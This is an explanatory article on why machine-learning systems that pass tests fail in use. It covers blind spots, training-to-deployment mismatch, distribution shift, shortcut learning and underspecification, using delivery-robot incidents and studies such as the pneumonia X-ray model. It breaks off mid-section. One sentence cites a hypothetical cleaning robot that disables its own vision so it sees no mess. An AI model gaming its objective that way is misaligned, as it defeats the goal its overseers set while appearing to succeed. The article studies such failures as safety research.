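# Failures of AI systems from blind spots, training-to-deployment mismatch and distribution shift

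## Why can a system pass its tests and still fail in use?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn their behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by engineers. Most current AI works this way, including email spam filters and driverless cars. These systems often score well in testing and then make mistakes in use that their scores gave no reason to expect. Many of these failures happen because the system never learned to handle a situation, because its training differed from the job, or because the world differs from its data. Mistakes are more serious when the software controls a machine, such as a car or a robot arm, because they can injure someone.

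### How engineers train and test a model

A delivery robot that carries meals along city pavements might use a model that takes in a camera image and identifies what is ahead as a pedestrian, kerb, dog or clear path. The model is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. To train it, engineers collect images and label each one with the right answer. A training program then runs an image through the model, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the numbers so that the same image would produce a smaller error next time. After many passes over the collection, the errors on those images become small.

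That alone proves little, since a model with enough adjustable numbers can memorise its examples. So the engineers set part of the collection aside before training and use it only at the end. The test score is the share of these held-out images that the model gets right. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

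In the classical set-up, as *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) describes it, all the labelled examples come from a single distribution, meaning the full range of situations that could turn up, each with its probability. When engineers shuffle one collection of images and split it in two, the two halves are almost certain to be alike, so the test score is a fair estimate of how the model would do on further images from the same source. Using the score to predict how the model will perform in use means assuming that the images it receives there also come from that source.

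*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, points out that textbook techniques assume identical distributions in training and testing. It adds that the conditions in which people use a system will differ from those in which it was developed. Its example is a spam filter that took a few years to build, by which time the spam had changed.

### What the score measures

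Write P for the training distribution, the probabilities with which different situations appear in the data the model learned from. Write Q for the deployment distribution, the probabilities with which situations appear where the system is at work. Let x be an input, y the right answer and f(x) the model's answer, and let the loss L be 0 when the two answers agree and 1 when they do not. The probability of a mistake is then the average loss over all possible cases, with each case weighted by how likely it is; Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, give it in this form. Two such averages matter:

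error under P = average of L(y, f(x)) when cases occur as in P

error under Q = average of L(y, f(x)) when cases occur as in Q

The held-out images are a sample from P, so the share of mistakes on them estimates the first quantity, the error under P. A bigger test makes that estimate more precise, but it still doesn't measure the error under Q, which is the one that affects people on the pavement. If a model errs on 1.3% of 10,000 held-out images, the statistical uncertainty in its error under P is about a tenth of a percentage point. With a million images, it shrinks to about a hundredth.

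Even where P and Q are the same, an average can hide a weakness. Suppose that 98% of the scenes the robot meets are ordinary and that it gets 99.5% of them right. The other 2% are unusual, and there it manages only 60%. Its overall accuracy is

0.98 × 99.5% + 0.02 × 60% = 98.7%.

A model that was right 98.7% of the time in every kind of scene would have the same score. But the first model fails in 40% of unusual scenes, which make up only 2% of the total yet produce about 62% of its mistakes. If the unusual scenes are the ones with wheelchair users, that small group bears most of the errors.

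The same arithmetic shows how a change in the world can expose a hidden weakness. If we sort all scenes into kinds and let e(k) be the model's error rate on kind k, the error under P is the sum of P(k) × e(k) over all kinds, and the error under Q is the sum of Q(k) × e(k). If the robot moves to a district around a hospital, where unusual scenes make up 20% of the total, its accuracy drops to 91.6%. The drop comes entirely from the different mix of scenes, since the model's error rate on each kind is unchanged.

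This would be less worrying if the robot slowed down whenever it was likely to be wrong. Most models attach a probability to each answer, called their confidence, and a designer can make the robot stop or call a person when confidence is low. But confidence can stay high when accuracy collapses. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of speech recognisers trained on clean recordings, which perform very poorly on noisy speech and are often highly confident in their wrong answers. Some of the researchers had seen this happen in their own systems.

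### Three sources of failure

A blind spot is a recognisable kind of situation in which a system is often wrong and gives no sign of it. Suppose the delivery robot has never met a mobility scooter. Its model has no category for one, so it confidently labels the scooter a "pedestrian", the nearest category it has, and the robot plans its path around somebody moving at walking pace. In *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares*, Lichtenberg (2025) reports that a Serve Robotics robot froze in front of a pet baby goat in Los Angeles. The company's co-founder, MJ Burk Chun, called the goat a "long tail problem". The long tail is the many situations that are each rare but together make up a real share of what a system meets. Freezing was a fairly good outcome because it at least showed that something was wrong, whereas a robot with a full blind spot for the goat would have driven on.

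Training-to-deployment mismatch is a difference between how engineers trained a system and the job they give it. Suppose the delivery robot learned to drive in a simulator where its wheels always grip perfectly. Braking late works there, so it learns to brake late. On wet leaves it then slides off the kerb, even if its cameras and its model of the scene are faultless. Amodei and colleagues recommend simulators as a safer place for trial and error, but add that simulators can't perfectly capture many complex situations. The mismatch can also lie in the objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down. In their running example, an office-cleaning robot is rewarded for an environment free of messes, and it might disable its own vision so that it finds none.

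Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q, whether in the inputs, how often each answer occurs, or the relationship between inputs and answers. The delivery robot did well in a mild city, and its owners now send it to a snowy one. Snow hides the kerbs, people walk in the road, and heavy coats change pedestrians' outlines. Serve Robotics faced a smaller shift when it expanded from Los Angeles to Miami Beach. According to Lichtenberg, the company had tuned its cautious routing for fast, crowded intersections, and this worked poorly in Miami Beach because drivers there tend to cruise.

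These definitions overlap. A blind spot can exist without a distribution shift. Suppose mobility scooters appear in one scene out of 5,000, both in the training data and on the street. P and Q agree, but the model may learn almost nothing from so few examples. A test of 10,000 scenes would contain about two scooters, and a robot that got both wrong would lose only 0.02 percentage points of accuracy. If scooters appear on the street but not in the training data, P and Q differ, and the failure counts as both a blind spot and a distribution shift.

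Not every shift does harm. A robot that detects obstacles by laser will probably work just as well in a city with different-coloured paving, and one that moves from a crowded centre to a quiet suburb may well make fewer mistakes than its test score implied. The effect depends on how well the model handles the new inputs, which cannot be judged from the size of the change alone.

Mismatch should be kept separate from distribution shift for two reasons. First, it results from choices that engineers could have made differently and is present on the robot's first day of work, whereas snow arrives from outside. Second, a wrong objective stays wrong even when P and Q are identical, so matching the data would not fix it. Mismatch is still the hardest category to keep separate, because one could treat the simulator as P and the street as Q, and count the slippery leaves as another shift.

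Real accidents rarely fit a single category. On 22 March 2026 a Serve robot crashed through the glass of a bus shelter in Chicago. According to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), the company found that three sensors had failed at once and that the glass was hard to see in the robot's own video. Failing to detect clear glass looks like a blind spot. But Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, also likened the robots to self-driving cars that run into things simulators do not yet model, which would make the crash a case of training-to-deployment mismatch. He was also willing to bet that the light played a part, because dirt and snow make a shelter's glass easier to detect in winter and a rainstorm can turn it transparent again, which would be a distribution shift. Kumar was guessing, and all three explanations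 may be true. Two days later a Coco Robotics robot hit another shelter. Coco partly blamed dull light, but also a remote operator who had decided to steer through the shelter, so failures in use can also start outside the model.

### From answers to actions

So far the model has only named things. A robot must also choose what to do, and the learned rule it uses to choose is called its policy. On a pavement, the robot repeats a loop in which the policy selects an action based on sensor readings, the motors carry it out, and the sensors take new readings that depend partly on that action. The policy therefore shapes part of its own deployment distribution. This makes a test on stored images harder to trust, because those images stay the same whatever the model answers.

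A collision in West Hollywood in September 2025 shows how a robot and a person can affect each other's movements. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) describes how a Serve robot repeatedly swerved into the path of Mark Chaney's mobility scooter and then braked, so that Chaney ran into it as he accelerated to get around it. "Everywhere that I moved, it blocks," Chaney said. The company said that a safety system meant to predict where pedestrians want to go and give way to them had instead put the robot in the way. It described the robot's final full stop as its fail-safe state. Serve also said that it designs and tests its robots to navigate safely around wheelchairs and similar devices. If so, unfamiliarity with mobility scooters does not explain the collision. One incident cannot show how often such errors occur, but this one shows that testing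 around mobility devices had not ruled out a failure with a person who kept reacting to the robot.

Policies can also be excellent within a narrow P. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US National Academies expert committee, describes a drone race in which a policy trained by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the track was changed slightly, human champions easily outperformed the drones.

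### Where the problem got its name

Researchers studied the gap between P and Q before they agreed on a name for it. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reviewed work mostly from the 2000s and found terms including "concept drift", "changing environments", "population drift" and "fracture points". They complained that the inconsistent terms made papers hard to find. The 2009 volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, the first collection on the subject, introduced the name "dataset shift". "Distribution shift" now usually means the same thing.

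Most of this work treated distributional shift as a statistical problem in which predictions get worse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) placed it among the causes of accidents and listed robustness to it as one of five practical research problems. According to the paper, a model that meets a new distribution should often perform well, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot does neither when it meets its first office pet and tries to wash it with soap. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) also listed distributional shift as a safety problem for learning agents and cited the 2009 volume on it, which connected the safety research to the earlier statistical work.

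The National Academies report finds that current machine-learning components fall short of the standards for safety-critical systems, those that can injure people. The components rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events, and they cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. The report compares the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, with a common requirement for safety-critical systems. The best accuracy is 97.0%, while the requirement allows one error in a billion. The comparison is rough because mislabelling a photograph is not the same as causing an accident. The report recommends that engineers build systems that stay safe when a model errs, rather than expect a single model to close the gap. For instance, a system could include radar that still works when camera-based recognition fails.

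The committee explains that this gap is hard to see in advance because a learned component's specification is its training examples, whereas engineers can check an ordinary component against a written specification. If the examples include no mobility scooters, a requirement is missing, and engineers have no document in which to look it up. Methods that try to detect unfamiliar inputs have the same problem, because they too assume that the training data vary in every way that will matter later. According to the committee, engineers cannot check that assumption before deployment.

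## What are blind spots, and why does the system miss them?

A robot that calls a person when its confidence is low can still make mistakes when its confidence is high. *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, distinguishes these two kinds of mistake with terms borrowed from Donald Rumsfeld, a former US defence secretary. A known unknown is an input the model gets wrong with low confidence, and an unknown unknown is one it gets wrong with high confidence. In these terms, a blind spot is a group of unknown unknowns that share a feature a person could name.

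### Looking in the wrong place

Engineers who hunt for mistakes often start with the cases where the model is least sure, since most mistakes are there. This finds known unknowns but misses the mistakes the model makes confidently. Random checks do little better when the important cases are rare. Attenberg and colleagues consider a filter for hate speech, which makes up less than 0.1% of web pages. If the filter correctly classifies 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that the filter missed. Those pages also include about 1,000 harmless ones that the filter wrongly flagged.

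So the researchers turned the search into a game and paid online workers to find pages that would fool the filter. The payment rose with the filter's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents a page. In an early version, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the filter had flagged, because these were easier to find, so the researchers split the game into two tasks. In the final version, the hate-speech filter had misclassified 27% of the pages that workers submitted. Reviewers who checked a sample spread evenly across confidence levels found errors in 9%. For an adult-content filter, the figures were 25% and 16%. These percentages measure how well each search works, not how often the filters fail in use. About a quarter of the errors that workers found were pages that the filter had passed as harmless with 100% confidence.

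Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, show how such errors arise. They trained models to tell cats from dogs, using only pictures of black dogs and of cats that were not black. Colour separates those two groups perfectly, so a model can rely on colour alone and make no mistakes in training. It then labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence. Because it mislabels nearly every white dog in this way, the errors form a blind spot rather than a set of unrelated mistakes.

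### Three causes

The simplest cause is a shortage of examples. Training lowers the average error, so if one training scene in 5,000 contains a mobility scooter, getting every scooter right improves the average no more than fixing the same number of other scenes. White dogs are the extreme case. The training data had none, so relying on colour, which worked only by coincidence, did not raise the model's training error. The natural remedy is to add more examples.

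More examples do not help if a model's internal description of the world leaves out something the model needs to choose the right action. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that learn by trial and error in a simulator. Its example is a driving simulator with no emergency vehicles. A car trained there represents the road the same way whether or not an ambulance is behind the car, so it keeps driving when it should pull over, however much it practices in the simulator. The paper defines a simulator state as a blind spot if at least one real situation looks like that state to the agent and makes its chosen action unacceptable.

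Under this definition, a single bad outcome proves that a state is a blind spot. A state may still be one after a thousand good outcomes, because the next road that looks the same may have an ambulance on it. Perfect calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, doesn't help either. Suppose that 1% of the roads that look alike to the car have an ambulance on them. The best the car can do is keep driving, which is right 99% of the time. A model that reports 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated but wrong about every ambulance.

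Ramakrishnan and colleagues had the agent learn where its blind spots probably are, from a limited number of expert corrections or demonstrations, and ask for help there. In two simulated games, this predicted blind spots better than simpler methods. The method depends on the missing feature being correlated with something the agent can observe. For example, an agent with no concept of an ambulance might still learn that it needs help near large vehicles of a certain colour. Demonstrations sometimes worked badly because they didn't cover important errors the agent would make.

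In other cases the sensor never records the difference. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, captures three-dimensional shape but not colour, and that cameras have the opposite limitation. A robot with only lidar cannot tell a red traffic light from a green one, no matter how good its model is or how large its training set. Engineers can roughly distinguish this problem from a poor internal description by showing a person the recorded sensor data. If the person can see the ambulance in the recording, engineers can change the model or its training, but if nobody could see it, the robot needs another sensor.

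### Why confidence stays high far from the data

Mathematically, a very common type of neural network tends to become more confident, rather than less, as its inputs become stranger.

A network that sorts images gives each label a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. Unless engineers add one, there is no label for "something else", so the known labels share the whole 100% even when none of them fits. With two labels, the confidence in the winner depends only on the gap d between the two scores:

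confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a large gap gives nearly 100%.

Many networks consist of units called ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. As long as no unit switches between these two modes, the network computes its scores with a single linear formula, Vx + a, where x is the input and V and a are fixed. The units therefore divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own V and a.

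If any input x is multiplied by a growing number t, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, as a lemma in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) states. In that region, a single linear formula gives the scores, so the gap between them grows in proportion to t. If the gap is 0.5 × t, the confidence is 73% at t = 2, 99.3% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 20, although the input has only moved further from the training data. The one exception is when the two leading scores grow at exactly the same rate. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that these networks almost always give high confidence far from their training data.

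The theorem relies on scaling inputs up without limit, but pixels have a maximum brightness. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that arbitrarily high confidence is therefore out of reach for photographs. The theorem still shows that nothing in the design of these networks makes confidence fall with distance, but it doesn't predict how confident a robot will be about a particular object, such as a baby goat.

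Hein and colleagues also proposed a training method for images that lowers confidence far from the training data, and it did not raise the error on ordinary test images. The 2023 paper adds an extra class that dominates far from the data. Both methods address inputs that are very different from the training set. They would probably not help with a white dog, which looks much like the black dogs in training apart from its colour.

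### Estimating how much the data have missed

Nobody can list the situations that are missing from a training set, but it is possible to estimate how often they will turn up. The method is Good–Turing estimation, named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. Suppose that engineers log n scenes and sort them into kinds. Let f1 be the number of kinds that appear in the log exactly once. Then

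chance that the next scene is of an unseen kind ≈ f1 / n

We can see why by removing one scene from the log and treating it as the next to arrive. Its kind is new if it is missing from the remaining n − 1 scenes, which happens only when it appeared exactly once in the full log. If we do this with each scene in turn, f1 of the n scenes are new.

Algebra gives the same result. Let P(k) be the probability of kind k. For kind k to appear exactly once, one of the n scenes must be of that kind and the other n − 1 must not. This has probability n × P(k) × (1 − P(k))^(n−1), and the expected value of f1 is the sum of these probabilities over all kinds. Dividing by n leaves the sum of P(k) × (1 − P(k))^(n−1), which is exactly the probability that a new scene belongs to a kind absent from n − 1 earlier scenes. In a long log, the difference between n − 1 and n scenes is negligible.

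Suppose a fleet of delivery robots has logged 1,000,000 scenes, and 2,000 kinds of scene appear in the log only once. The chance that the next scene is of an unseen kind is about 2,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.2%. If the fleet encounters 5 million scenes a week, about 10,000 of them will be of kinds missing from the log.

The estimate assumes that the scenes are independent and that future scenes will resemble the logged ones. Video frames are not independent. A scooter that stays in view for ten seconds fills many frames, so engineers who count frames instead of encounters will not record it as a single sighting, and their estimate will be too low. The second assumption fails when the system moves to another city. The estimate also does not measure whether the model will fail on the unseen kinds, and a robot may well steer around an object it has never encountered.

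The hardest choice is how to define a kind of scene, because the estimate depends on it. The estimate is zero if every scene counts as "a street", and 100% if kinds are so narrow that every scene is the only one of its kind.

### A claim that 95% is blind

That choice decides the main result of *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026), which extends the idea from kinds never seen to kinds seen too rarely. The paper defines blind-spot mass as the total probability of all kinds with fewer than a chosen minimum number of examples, τ. With τ = 5, it reports a blind-spot mass of 94.9% for both movement data from wrist sensors and hospital admissions. It presents this match as evidence that thin coverage is a general property of machine learning in use.

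The wrist data consist of 1,674 short recordings of 12 activities, such as walking and climbing stairs. If each activity counts as one kind, at most 11 kinds can have four recordings or fewer. Those kinds would hold at most 44 recordings, so the blind-spot mass cannot exceed 2.6%. Reaching 94.9% with the same recordings would take roughly 400 kinds or more. Pal and colleagues did divide the recordings much more finely, by sensor tilt and movement intensity, but they don't say how many kinds this produced. When they divided a public data set of 1,533 recordings from two people more finely, the number of kinds rose from 14 to 44 and then 78, and the blind-spot mass rose with it.

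The hospital figure comes from 275 admissions, grouped by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. Of these, 261 (94.9%) had a code that appeared in fewer than five admissions. The sample is so small that a diagnosis must account for nearly 2% of admissions to reach five. The two results agree to a tenth of a percentage point, but this is probably a coincidence, because they come from different data divided in different ways.

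The calculation also leaves out unseen kinds, which Good–Turing estimation is designed to account for. Pal and colleagues estimate each kind's probability by its share of the sample, so a kind with no examples gets a probability of zero. With τ = 1, their method would always give a blind-spot mass of zero, where Good–Turing gives f1 / n. Leaving out unseen kinds lowers the figure, while the fine division raises it.

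Even a correct figure would measure how thin the data are, not whether the model fails. A model that recognises walking at ten sensor angles may also recognise it at an eleventh, and according to the paper, high accuracy can coexist with a large blind-spot mass. The measure is more useful for comparing kinds of data within one fixed division. For example, the wrist data contain 307 recordings of walking but only 122 each of forward and backward falls, a difference that would matter to a maker of fall alarms.

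### Searching for hidden groups of errors

If errors cluster, finding one should help to find others. Lakkaraju and colleagues built a search on this idea. Their program groups a model's high-confidence predictions by similarity in features and confidence. A person labels a few items from each group, and the program then samples more often from the groups where errors turn up. In the cat and dog experiment, it soon sampled white cats less, which the model had seen in training, and kept returning to white chihuahuas and brown dogs. The search found errors more efficiently than checking the least confident predictions first. If the available features can't distinguish the failing group, however, it does no better than searching at random.

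Later programs look for groups among images that already have correct labels. Researchers call these groups slices, and call the task of finding them slice discovery or blind-spot discovery. A typical program turns each image into a list of numbers that represents its content, then clusters images with similar content and similar errors. A person then looks at each cluster and tries to say what its images have in common. Most of this research counts any group with unusually low accuracy as a blind spot, whether or not the model was confident, which is a broader meaning than the one used so far.

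These programs are hard to evaluate because nobody knows all the blind spots of a real model. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, therefore planted blind spots themselves. They generated simple pictures of coloured shapes and trained models to say whether a picture contained a square. They mislabelled the training images in chosen groups, such as pictures with both a square and a circle. The models were about 99% accurate outside those groups and almost always wrong inside them. They made 100 such set-ups, each with one to three blind spots, and ran four discovery programs on them. They then planted blind spots such as "zebras" or "elephants with people" in models trained on real photographs from COCO, a large public image collection. The table gives the average share of planted blind spots that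 each program found.

| Program | Generated shapes | COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

PlaneSpot is the team's own program. The drop on photographs is worse than it looks because the researchers also relaxed the standard for counting a blind spot as found, from recovering 80% of the group's images in the first experiment to 50% in the second. All four programs did worse when a model had several blind spots, often because they merged two into one. On photographs, all four also had more trouble with narrow groups like "elephants with people" than with broad ones like "zebras". This is a problem for the long tail, where most groups are narrow. Planted blind spots may also differ from natural ones, as Plumb and colleagues acknowledge, since few real models fail because every training image in a group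 was mislabelled.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested natural errors with human participants. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 images and asked them to write descriptions of where the model did badly. Some groups came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of the model's mistakes. For 136 of the students' 180 descriptions, the researchers could find at least 15 matching images on which to check the model. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general.

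By that standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot's groups and 35% for random mistakes. Only the difference between Domino and the random mistakes was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had done better than Domino in Plumb and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that success with planted blind spots is a poor guide to how well a program helps people.

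A student's description was no more likely to be correct when it fitted most of the images in a group. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two programs. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the programs are too good at picking out errors. If a model gets 90% of "zebras with people" right, a program can collect the other 10% and present them as a group, and anyone who sees it will conclude that the model fails on zebras with people. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups that the programs produced. Users of these tools therefore have to test each description on fresh images before acting on it.

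### What newer methods add

Since 2025, some researchers have tried to reduce the human labour. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a program chooses which examples a person should check for membership of a group, and tests it on online comments from a data set on toxic language. For one group, a program given 250 of about 12,500 labels recognised members with 85.8% accuracy. Groups defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, were easy to learn, but for groups defined by readers' reactions, such as sadness, accuracy barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. People had already defined all of these groups, so the experiment shows how few labels a program needs to learn a known group, but not whether it can discover a new one.

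*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why a group fails. It uses models that first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then choose a label from those concepts alone. This separates errors in predicting the concepts from errors in choosing the label. In a task where the model adds two handwritten digits, one group of errors came from misreading a 3 as a 2. In another group, the model read both 1s correctly but still got the sum wrong, because most pairs of 1s in training were red and these were not. The first group calls for a model that recognizes digits better, and the second calls for more training examples of the rare combination. On a test with bird photographs, 83% of the images most typical of the groups the method found belonged to the known failing groups, compared with 62% for Domino. However, someone must supply the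 list of concepts, and the explanations cannot include a concept missing from that list.

Another approach generates hard questions instead of sorting through old errors. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to ask questions about photographs that a second model would get wrong. A third model judged whether each question was fair and each answer correct. The second model failed on 47.6% of the valid questions, against 39.9% for the best method without this kind of training. When the researchers stopped rewarding variety, the failure rate rose to 66.7%, but the first model learned to repeat a few types of question, such as "How many...?". The failure rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how much a search has discovered.

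The three models tested were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The largest had mostly overcome some weaknesses. For example, its failure rate for spotting fine differences was 12%, compared with 58% for the smallest. It was only slightly better at recognizing signs, with a failure rate of 50% compared with 58%. The questions were chosen to be hard, so these rates do not show how often such a model misreads signs in use. The scoring is also imperfect, since human judges agreed with the automatic evaluator about wrong answers only 75% of the time.

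*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose conditions under which an object detector might fail, drawing on general knowledge and descriptions of the images. A second model scores how well each object fits each condition, and the method keeps a condition only if errors become more common as the fit improves. The method found, for example, that the detectors mistook dumpsters for trucks. The Apple team tested it on 21 types of detection failure defined by three experts. On average, 73% of the ten best matches for each type were correct, compared with 63% for the strongest earlier method. Finding a blind spot also helped to repair it. Extra training that emphasised bicycles partly hidden by a person raised a detector's score on bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary extra training on bicycles raised it only to 28.6.

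The test favours failures that experts had already noticed, because the team removed all other errors from the data. But a language model can suggest a situation that is missing from the images, which a program that only sorts existing errors cannot do. Confirming the suggestion is harder. For example, the program could not confirm or reject the condition "cars occluded severely by trees" because the data contained too few such cars. Similarly, a language model could suggest mobility scooters to the makers of a delivery robot, but they would still have to film some to test the suggestion.

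## What does a model learn in place of the intended task?

The model that called white dogs cats was correctly applying the rule it had learned, which was to sort animals by colour. Sorting by shape would have produced the same training error, so the error gave no reason to prefer shape. With most training data, several rules fit equally well, but they can give very different answers once the data change.

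### Rules that fit equally well

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have sorted these pictures by at least three features: the object's shape, its number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or its location. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance on pictures where location no longer predicted the label, so it had learned to sort by location.

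Location was a shortcut here, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. A held-out test cannot reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut works just as well on the held-out pictures.

A network tends to learn whichever rule is easiest for it. According to Geirhos and colleagues, which rule is easiest depends on the network's design, the data, the loss and the procedure that adjusts the weights. The usual loss drives little further learning once a simple rule separates the labels. A network's design can rule out a shortcut. For example, a convolutional network could not have sorted the stars and moons by location, because it applies the same small detectors all over a picture. Adding more data often doesn't help, since the new data can contain the same shortcut, as when cows mostly stand on grass however many photographs one collects.

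### The pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random scan with pneumonia higher than a random scan without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.931 on held-out scans from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on scans from an Indiana hospital network that had supplied no training data.

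The disease rates suggest why. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans but only 1.2% of the NIH scans, so knowing where a scan came from helps a lot in predicting the diagnosis. Imagine a program that ignores the lungs and simply ranks every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan. Let p be the share of pneumonia scans that come from Mount Sinai, which is 91.5%, and q the share of pneumonia-free scans that come from NIH, which is 79.9%. The program ranks a pair correctly if the pneumonia scan is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. If both are from the same place, they tie, which counts as half. So

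AUC = p × q + ½ × [p × (1 − q) + (1 − p) × q] = (p + q) / 2 ≈ 0.86.

Zech and colleagues ran this check on the held-out scans and got 0.861.

The team trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified 99.95% of NIH scans and 99.98% of Mount Sinai scans. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image was a strong clue, but covering it would not have solved the problem, because most other parts of the image also revealed the source. When the researchers divided NIH scans into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

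The team then tested directly whether the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue, since the evidence so far doesn't prove it. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients. In each set, half the patients came from each institution and 5% overall had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two institutions.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two institutions | AUC, Indiana |
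|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the hospitals it was trained on, but it did no better in Indiana. It is less clear whether the shortcut also made the network worse in Indiana, because the data from there included only 39 pneumonia cases, which leaves the figures in the last column uncertain by nearly 0.1 either way.

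The original network did learn something about pneumonia, but much less than one would infer from its headline AUC of 0.931. Within a single hospital, where the hospital's identity is no help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Geirhos and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they say it reached its score "without learning much about pneumonia at all".

Training and testing at a single hospital would not remove the risk. A network could separate Mount Sinai's emergency-department scans from its ward scans without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and one make stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked at the images by hand. Some shortcuts work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model might learn to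 detect the tube. Such a model would pass tests on other hospitals' archives but miss patients who have not yet been treated.

### Equal scores, different models

Using the hospital as a cue raised the pneumonia network's test score, so a search for the best score would favour a model that uses it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examine cases where no rule scores clearly better than the others. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data. Such models may behave very differently on other data.

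One of their examples is an epidemic forecast. Let I be the number of infected people, S the number who can still catch the disease and N the population. Let β be the rate at which an infected person passes the disease on, and D the average number of days a person stays infectious. Then

change in I per day = β × (S/N) × I − I/D.

Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and the right-hand side becomes (β − 1/D) × I. Early case counts therefore determine β − 1/D but not β or D separately. Cases grow at a rate of 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with D = 10 and less than 5% with D = 2. In the researchers' simulations, the value of D at which the fitting program started determined the forecast.

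Neural networks have millions of such numbers, and training starts them at random values set by a number called the seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image model, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger model also trained on a much bigger image collection, varying only the random choices in its final stage of training. They then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test leaves out. Some used ImageNet pictures with heavy artificial damage, and another used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

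| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

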